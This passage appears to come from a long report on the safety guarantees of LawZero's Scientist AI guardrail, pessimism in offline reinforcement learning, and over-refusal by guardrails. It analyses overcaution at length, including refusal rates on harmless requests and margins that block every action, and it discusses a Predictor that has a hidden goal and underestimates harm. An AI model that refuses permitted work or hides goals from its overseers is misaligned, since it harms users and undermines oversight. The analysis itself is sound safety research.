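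A log-odds margin also suits the guardrail's comparison between release and silence. If each of the two log-odds can be wrong by up to m, the excess can be wrong by up to 2m, so designers can lower the threshold by 2m. An additive margin gives almost no control over the excess. With d = 0.01, a default action with an estimated harm probability of 0.001 could have a true probability of zero, which would make the excess infinite. The paper avoids infinities by raising every probability below a small cutoff to the cutoff. With a cutoff of one in a million, the excess could still be as high as 9.5. The cutoff also hides any increase in harm probability that stays below it.

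Claim 4.18 and Assumption 4.13 both use additive errors, so they don't imply a useful log-odds margin for small probabilities. An additive error of 0.0001, for example, is a hundred times as large as a probability of one in a million.

### Typical queries and dangerous queries

Both statements also concern the share of queries on which Q is accurate, not each query. Suppose the error exceeds d on fewer than 0.1 percent of queries, and 0.05 percent of an agent's proposed actions are dangerous. The Predictor could then be badly wrong about every dangerous action and still meet the condition. If one action in a million is dangerous and the guardrail must judge 99 percent of the dangerous actions correctly, the share of inaccurate queries has to be below about one in 100 million, unless someone can show that the errors fall on other queries.

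The paper's result on *epistemic caution* has the same limit. For a small number ρ, the Predictor fails on a query if its estimate is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 but the exact posterior is more than ρ from that endpoint. With ρ = 0.006, the estimate of 0.0027 in the three-theory example is a failure, because it is below 0.003 while the exact posterior is above 0.006. Such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training (Proposition 4.14), because every failure involves an error above ρ/2 and the paper already assumes that errors of that size become rare (Assumption 4.13).

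The paper acknowledges that, after any finite amount of training, there may be unusual queries on which the Predictor is overconfident. A summary of a talk by Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, makes the stronger claim that we can trust such a system when it expresses high confidence. The paper supports this for typical queries after enough training, but a guardrail also has to work on the unusual ones.

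An agent that learns what the guardrail accepts can also change which queries are typical, and the paper leaves adversarial queries for future work.

### Comparing direct and averaged answers

Some errors can be detected without knowing P_n. By the laws of probability, the Predictor's direct answer should equal the answer averaged over all explanations. If the two differ, at least one is wrong, just as when two runs disagree.

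Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, measured this gap in seven current language models, none of which LawZero had trained. In one task, a model read a log of a machine's symptoms and estimated the probability of an event. In separate calls, it estimated the probability of each possible fault and the probability of the event given each fault. Potash then combined these estimates and compared the result with the model's direct estimate.

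The average gap ranged from 0.08 in log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Within every model, direct answers tended to be less accurate when the gap was larger. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap was above 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1. A guardrail could therefore abstain when the gap is large.

A small gap is much less informative. Even when GPT-6.1 Sol's two answers were within 0.1 of each other, its direct answer was off by 0.25 on average. Averaging over explanations did not always improve accuracy. When the gap exceeded 0.5, the averaged answer was usually more accurate for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it was less accurate on average for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Potash kept the true probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, so the test did not cover rare harms.

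LawZero's training would penalise inconsistencies of this kind, which should make the gap smaller. That would also make the gap a weaker warning sign, because a network's answers can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

### What the safety theorem covers

The paper's main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor that has a hidden goal and underestimates harm in a coordinated way. The paper calls a Predictor *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail, rather than never answering, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit the designers choose. The probability of H in this definition comes from P_n, not from the real world.

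To state the theorem, we sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band among randomly initialised networks. Let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. Theorem 5.26 then says that, at every step of training,

probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R

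For example, if at most one network in a billion is dangerous in every band, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous network is at most one in a million. The proof applies both limits within each band and then sums the results across bands.

The theorem is easy to prove because it assumes a finite C, and it is useful only if C × R is small. The paper acknowledges that neither number can be computed directly in practice. It argues that C should be small because LawZero's training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers, so nothing in the training directly favours a harmful plan. It argues that R should be small because serious harm usually requires many errors that fit together.

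The paper illustrates the second point with a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users. The guardrail would have to misjudge perhaps 100 critical messages per user, or 10,000 in all. If the misjudgements were independent and each had a 1 percent probability, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper offers this figure only as an illustration, and its theorem does not assume independence.

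R could be far larger if errors share a cause. A Predictor that has lost one theory about how vulnerable people react might misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. If 1 percent of the Predictors in a band have this gap, and the gap is enough to cause the harm, R is at least 0.01. An appendix to the paper describes a version of this problem, in which dangerous Predictors may not be rare if harmful errors barely change the loss. The paper recommends giving safety questions a minimum weight in training, which should help if the errors raise the loss on those questions.

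Testers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses. According to the paper, such tests cannot prove that R is small.

The safety argument also assumes that the guardrail would be adequate if it used the exact P_n. Checking each answer separately does not establish this, because small risks can accumulate. If 1,000 answers each added 0.01 to the log-odds of harm, the log-odds would rise by 10 and the odds would rise about 22,000-fold.

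Several dangers are outside the theorem's scope:

- uncoordinated honest mistakes that result from too little data or computation
- deliberate misuse by people
- hazards that the data do not reveal, so that even P_n underestimates them
- agents built on top of the Predictor.

The first exclusion covers much of the inference error that a margin is meant to absorb, so designers could not use a small C × R to decide how large d should be. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the argument "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee". It also says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Every margin still trades some usefulness for safety, because it also blocks some harmless answers.

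### The reply to the intractability objection

An appendix to the paper gives two reasons to trust a system that only approximates an intractable posterior: guarantees in learning theory commonly assume enough data and computation, and averaging over explanations reduces the error. Designers can allow for the remaining error with cautious thresholds and margins, and the system should prefer to abstain when its uncertainty is large. Elsewhere, the paper states that approximation errors do not create a reward for the Predictor to steer the world.

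That last point reasonably answers the worry about hidden goals, but the rest of the reply depends on someone knowing roughly how large the error is. A designer who doesn't know d cannot tell whether a margin is conservative, and abstention helps only if the system detects its own uncertainty.

### Engineer AI

In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) objects to using neural networks for the guardrail at all. He compares a neural network to a calculator that looks up every product in a huge table of unknown origin. If 120 multiplications come out right, we know only that those 120 entries are right. We trust an ordinary calculator because engineers can prove, from a theory of how it works, that it multiplies any two numbers correctly. Worden argues that nobody can construct such a theory for a network with billions of connections.

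He proposes an "Engineer AI" that would design devices, such as computer programs, together with a theory of how each one works. People would use the theory and tests to prove that the device is safe, and ordinary software would check the proofs. The guardrail would then apply when the device is built rather than each time it acts. A proof could take days to produce, but it would cover every later use, so nobody would have to estimate a margin for each query.

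Worden tried a small version of the idea by asking several AI services to write a program that computes the area of a circle from the points where it crosses two axes, and to explain why the program works. Most but not all of the programs were correct, and some explanations did not match the program. In his scheme, a checker would keep rejecting faulty proofs until the AI produced a valid one.

Worden also argues that a Bayesian inference is easier to verify than to create, because a computer can check the sums by random sampling. This is true when the hypotheses in the chain of reasoning are already on the list. But random sampling can miss theory 3 whether it is used to produce an answer or to check one. Engineer AI also needs a model of the world to prove that a device is safe in use. Worden thinks this model must include people and societies, and he calls building it a daunting research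 challenge.

### Prototypes and outside criticism

Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) describes an organisation of about 40 people whose immediate goal is a guardrail that attaches to existing models. The research listed on LawZero's website in late November 2026 included no test of a trained Predictor. The paper suggests fine-tuning an ordinary language model with the new objective as an early experiment, although the final Predictor would not start from such a model.

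Most outside criticism so far concerns the design rather than measured performance. The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the method would fall short in both theory and practice, and that success would lead to the same alignment failures as AI agents. A commenter on the forum version of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* questions the line between predictors and agents, arguing that a network that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone uses its ratings to choose moves. The 2026 paper accepts that a system built around the Predictor may be an agent even if the Predictor is not.

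*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) examines predictions that affect their own truth. A public warning of a bank run can cause one, so either a 5 percent forecast or a 90 percent forecast might prove accurate if released. LawZero's design leaves the choice between such forecasts to the Scaffold, the ordinary code around the Predictor, which, as the paper notes, moves the problem there. LawZero requires the Scaffold to follow written criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower estimated risk of harm, but that estimate comes from Q.

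Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in 2026, reports that critics doubt the approach would be technically solid in practice. They also fear it will arrive too late, because the most advanced AI is improving quickly and is expensive to match. Bengio told Wiblin that new research could extend the Predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. *AI Safety* (2026) instead treats the Predictor as one layer of protection and recommends adding partly independent checks and operational controls.

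## What pessimism costs in offline reinforcement learning and AI guardrails

Researchers have measured the downsides of pessimism most thoroughly in *offline reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and rewards and cannot try out actions during training. Health records and logs of human driving are typical data. These records may cover some actions thousands of times and others hardly at all, so the agent has to decide how much weight to give a good result that appears only once or twice.

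### A penalty for poorly covered actions

Suppose each of twenty options pays out half the time, and the records contain four tries of each. There is a 72 percent chance that at least one option paid out on all four tries. An agent that picks the option with the highest average will then choose one that was just lucky. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this *spurious correlation*. The agent's choice and the errors in its estimates come from the same data, so it tends to choose options it overrates.

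A pessimistic agent subtracts a penalty that is larger where data are scarcer, and picks the action with the highest *lower confidence bound*:

lower bound = estimated value − penalty

Suppose a pessimistic agent subtracts a penalty of 1/√n from each option's average reward, where n is the number of recorded tries, and picks the option with the highest resulting lower bound. An option with 10,000 tries and an average of 0.6 gets a lower bound of 0.59. An option with only two tries, both with a reward of 1, gets 0.29. The agent therefore picks the first option, which is a mistake if the second is really better. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value is high.

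The guarantee takes one line to prove. Suppose the estimate for every action a is within Γ(a) of its true value, and Γ(a) is the penalty. Let â be the action the agent picks and a\* the best action. Then

value of â ≥ lower bound of â ≥ lower bound of a\* ≥ value of a\* − 2Γ(a\*)

The agent loses at most twice the penalty on the best action, no matter how poorly the data cover the other actions. Jin and colleagues extend this to sequences of decisions, where the penalties along the best policy's path add up. They prove that, for one standard class of problems, no method can do much better in the worst case.

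The proof requires a certified error bound, meaning a penalty that is, with high probability, at least as large as the error.

Two methods from 2020 turned the idea into practical algorithms that learn a model of the environment and train the agent inside it. *MOPO* (2020) subtracts a multiple of the model's estimated uncertainty from every reward. MOReL, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), builds a pessimistic model that discourages the agent from leaving known regions. The theorem in *MOPO* also assumes a valid limit on the model's error. In practice, the method sets that limit with heuristics based on an ensemble of models, according to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024). The models in an ensemble can all give similar but wrong predictions, as can repeated runs of an inference. Even so, *Uncertainty-Aware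 Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses penalties of this kind to train real robots.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, weaken the theoretical case for pessimism. For single choices, they compare pessimistic agents, which subtract a penalty for uncertainty, with agents that ignore uncertainty and optimistic agents, which add a bonus for it. All three have nearly the same worst-case guarantee. Pessimism does well when the records contain many tries of a good option, and optimism does well when the bad options were tried often and the good ones rarely.

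The first situation is usually more common. If five of ten options, chosen at random, have plentiful data and the rest have almost none, the pessimistic agent has at least a 99.6 percent chance of having the better performance bound. The case for pessimism therefore depends on what the people or systems that produced the records tended to do.

### Bayesian agents without the penalty

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) argue that a Bayesian agent can often do without pessimism. Their first example has two options, with records of only one, which gives a reward half the time. A pessimistic agent with a large enough penalty always picks the recorded option. Their Bayesian agent briefly tries the unknown option once deployed, then settles on whichever seems better. It loses a little reward if the unknown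 option is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

Their full method, Neubay, trains 100 models of the environment and treats them as equally likely samples from the posterior. Without a penalty, agents tend to overestimate rewards beyond the end of a simulated plan. Neubay therefore simulates much longer plans, often hundreds of steps, so that those later rewards are discounted more. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the estimated value of what follows a plan is multiplied by 0.95 if the plan has 5 steps and by 0.08 if it has 256.

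The table compares average scores in simulated robot tasks, where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert.

| Benchmark | Neubay | Best conservative method that learns a model |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit, object manipulation (6 datasets) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze, maze navigation (6 datasets) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

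Neubay is behind on all four averages, but it set the best score so far on 7 of the 33 datasets. Its performance depended largely on the kind of data. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour and on 5 of the 7 with medium-quality behaviour and moderate coverage. It was among the best on only 3 of the 15 with medium-quality behaviour and narrow coverage.

Ni and colleagues also added penalties to Neubay. On D4RL locomotion, small penalties made almost no difference, but the largest cut the average score from 80.1 to 57.4. On the four mazes where Neubay scored above zero, even the smallest penalty cut the average from 43 to 5. But on one dataset for a hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. The best penalty differs between datasets, and Ni and colleagues tuned several settings by testing agents in the true environment, which a developer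 cannot do if a failed test could be catastrophic.

A poor approximation of the posterior also reduces performance. Neubay's average score on D4RL locomotion fell from 80.1 to 65.9 when it used 5 models instead of 100.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a clearer win in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*. Their method, PSPO, draws from ten weighted models and averages 91.2 over 18 D4RL datasets, compared with 88.2 for the best rival and 65.1 for MOReL. They call it free of pessimism because it doesn't penalise uncertainty, but it does penalise departures from the recorded behaviour. Removing that penalty lowered the score on every dataset, by between 5 and 79 percent. PSPO's models also consistently predicted higher rewards than the agent earned. Such overestimates matter little if the agent still performs well, but a harm bound must never underestimate harm.

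These benchmarks measure reward, so they show how much pessimism lowers reward but not how much harm it prevents. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) argues that planning for the worst model causes excessive pessimism, because it puts all the weight on the most adversarial possibility. A safety guarantee, however, is meant to put all the weight on that possibility.

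*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a further drawback of pessimism for agents that keep learning in use. If early training gives an action almost no probability, later training may never rediscover it. The paper accepts that caution suits high-stakes uses. The Bayesian agent gains its advantage by trying unknown actions and learning from the results, which is useful only if the agent can survive the bad results. The Neubay paper likewise suggests restoring penalties where safety is critical.

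### How often guardrails block harmless requests

Guardrails on language models have a similar drawback, known as *over-refusal*. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example of a student who asks how not to "bomb" a test. A guardrail that reacts to the word "bomb" may block the question.

*PGuard* (2026) measures how often several guardrails block harmless requests. XSTest and OR-Bench are test sets built to provoke such mistakes.

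| Guardrail | Harmless requests | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| PGuard, best version | XSTest and OR-Bench | 6.1% |
| PGuard, other versions | XSTest and OR-Bench | 13.6–15.4% |
| NExT-Guard | XSTest and OR-Bench | 17.4% |
| SIREN | XSTest and OR-Bench | 22.4% |
| PGuard, all versions | Real-world text requests | 3.7–5.1% |
| PGuard, all versions | Real-world multimodal requests | 0.1–0.6% |

The choice of safeguard strongly affects how many harmless requests go unanswered. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts a request as unanswered whether a filter blocks it or the model refuses it. On 100 harmless requests, the unprotected model refused 8 percent. The unanswered share was 26 percent with a separate guard model and 39 percent with an added prompt that primes the model to refuse. On a sample from OR-Bench, the model with that prompt refused 86 percent of harmless requests.

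Whether such rates are acceptable depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose a guardrail catches 90 percent of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 4 percent of harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the guardrail blocks about 44 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. If one in ten is harmful, it blocks about four harmless requests for every ten harmful ones it stops.

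None of these safeguards computes a harm bound from a posterior, so the figures do not include any loss from adding a margin for inference error.

### Why the cost can arrive all at once

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 useful actions, of which 900 have a true harm probability of 0.0002 and 100 have a 0.005 probability. The designer multiplies every estimated harm probability by a safety margin, and the guardrail blocks any action for which the result exceeds 0.001.

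| Margin | Estimate for the 900 | Estimate for the 100 | Actions allowed | Expected harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 900 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.0008 | 0.02 | 900 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

With exact estimates, the guardrail blocks 100 actions and avoids 0.5 expected harms, or one harm per 200 blocked actions. A fourfold margin blocks the same 100 actions. A tenfold margin also blocks the other 900, which avoids another 0.18 expected harms, or one per 5,000 additional blocked actions.

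The 900 actions are all blocked at once when the margin passes 5 because they have the same risk. If their risks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.00001 to 0.001, each doubling of the margin would block about 135 more actions, and a tenfold margin would block 450. In the original example, a designer who sees that a fourfold margin blocks none of the 900 actions gets no warning that a sixfold margin would block everything. Similarly, in the exploding bandit, the guardrail with a very small α rejected almost everything.

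A margin is useful only if the estimates might be too low. Suppose the inference understates the risk of the 100 dangerous actions tenfold and gets the rest right. Without a margin, the guardrail allows all 1,000 actions, with 0.68 expected harms. Any margin above 2 and up to 5 blocks the dangerous actions and allows the others. But a designer who can prove only that the error is at most tenfold needs a margin of 10 for a valid bound, and that margin blocks all 1,000 actions. If the error is 25-fold or more, the dangerous actions' estimated risk is no higher than that of the others, so no margin can block them without blocking the others too.

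Safety margins multiply when several teams each add their own. Suppose one team doubles the estimates to allow for inference error, a second doubles them for flaws in the world model, and a third doubles them because the agent may search for loopholes. Any two of these margins multiply the estimates by 4, which doesn't hurt the agent's performance, but all three multiply them by 8, which blocks every action. The full factor is justified if all three errors can occur together at full size. If two teams are allowing for the same error, the second margin restricts the agent further without adding protection.

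Separate guardrails in series accumulate false alarms in a similar way. *CivicShield* (2026) models a government chatbot with seven layers of defence. If the layers err independently and any of them can block a request, together they wrongly block 7.8 percent of requests, or about 1.2 percent per layer. *CivicShield* calls this rate unacceptable for a public service and aims for less than 3 percent. In its design, an alarm from a single layer only raises a risk score, and some requests that would have been refused go to another service instead. These figures come from the model and were not measured.

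### Is overcaution a graceful failure?

In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen argues that a pessimistic agent that does too little fails gracefully, not catastrophically. One good reason to agree is that, during development, blocked actions are easy to count and users complain about them, so developers can find the problem and relax the margin. A missed danger, by contrast, may give no sign until the harm occurs.

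Inaction can also cause harm. An agent that refuses to install a security update leaves the computer open to attack. In the example, the tenfold margin avoids a risk of 0.0002 on each of the 900 actions. If the probability that not acting causes harm is above 0.0002, the tenfold margin increases the total harm.

Blocking an action also loses its benefit. A threshold of 0.001 makes sense if a typical action's benefit is about a thousandth as large as the harm it might cause. The 900 blocked actions would then have a total benefit equal to 0.9 harms, five times the 0.18 expected harms that blocking them prevents. Someone who finds 0.18 expected harms intolerable should lower the threshold openly, so that others can see and dispute the choice.

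People may also replace an unhelpful system with a less careful one. Hobbs and colleagues reported that pilots might switch off a collision-avoidance system after one needless pull-up, and a company can change its AI supplier. With no guardrail, the 1,000 actions cause 0.68 expected harms. If the chance that users remove the overcautious guardrail is above about 26 percent, that guardrail leads to more expected harm than the one that allows 900 actions.

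These objections are weaker when the possible harm is irreversible and far larger than any benefit from acting. If an agent could release a pathogen, wrongly doing nothing is usually better than wrongly acting. In everyday software tasks, overcaution is "graceful" only while someone monitors the blocked actions and can correct the margin before users give up on the system.

### Making caution cheaper

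Cohen suggests reducing the downsides of pessimism by making the agent pessimistic only about selected questions. It would then not have to assume the worst about far-fetched ones, such as whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. He also suggests finding ways to make harmful false models more complex, so that milder pessimism is enough to exclude the absurd ones.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, implement a similar division. Their agent starts with a safe but mediocre policy. Before each action, it adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking that action and then following the safe policy. If the total would reach the safety budget, the agent switches to the safe policy at once. Otherwise, it seeks high rewards and unfamiliar situations, gathering data that later reduce the need for caution.

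The method was tested on a small remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres. By the end of training, the car earned about twice the reward of the safe policy, and it stayed within the safety limit throughout. The guarantee assumes that the starting policy is safe and that the model's uncertainty estimates cover the truth. In the experiments, those estimates came from an ensemble, with no proof that they met this assumption.

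More data also help, but slowly. The penalty in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, so halving it takes four times as many visits. Cohen would add records of harmless actions. These records force the Adversary's world model to treat those actions as harmless, but they cannot rule out a disaster model like Cohen and Hutter's twin.

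A tighter error bound can reduce the loss from pessimism without changing the estimate. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) replaces a common penalty based on Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the most variable outcomes possible, with one based on Bernstein's, which uses the variance in the data. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a pessimistic algorithm with the Bernstein penalty needs close to the minimum possible number of samples.

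The difference between Hoeffding's inequality and a Bernstein bound is especially large for rare harms, because outcomes vary little from trial to trial. Suppose a repeatable action has caused harm in 0.02 percent of independent trials, and a designer wants 99 percent confidence that its harm probability is below 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 3.6 million trials, while a Bernstein bound requires about 25,000.

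A better proof about an approximate posterior can have the same effect. In the example with 1,000 actions, a designer who can prove only that the estimates are at most ten times too low must block every action. Proving that they are at most five times too low would let the 900 safer actions through again, without changing the model, data or estimates.
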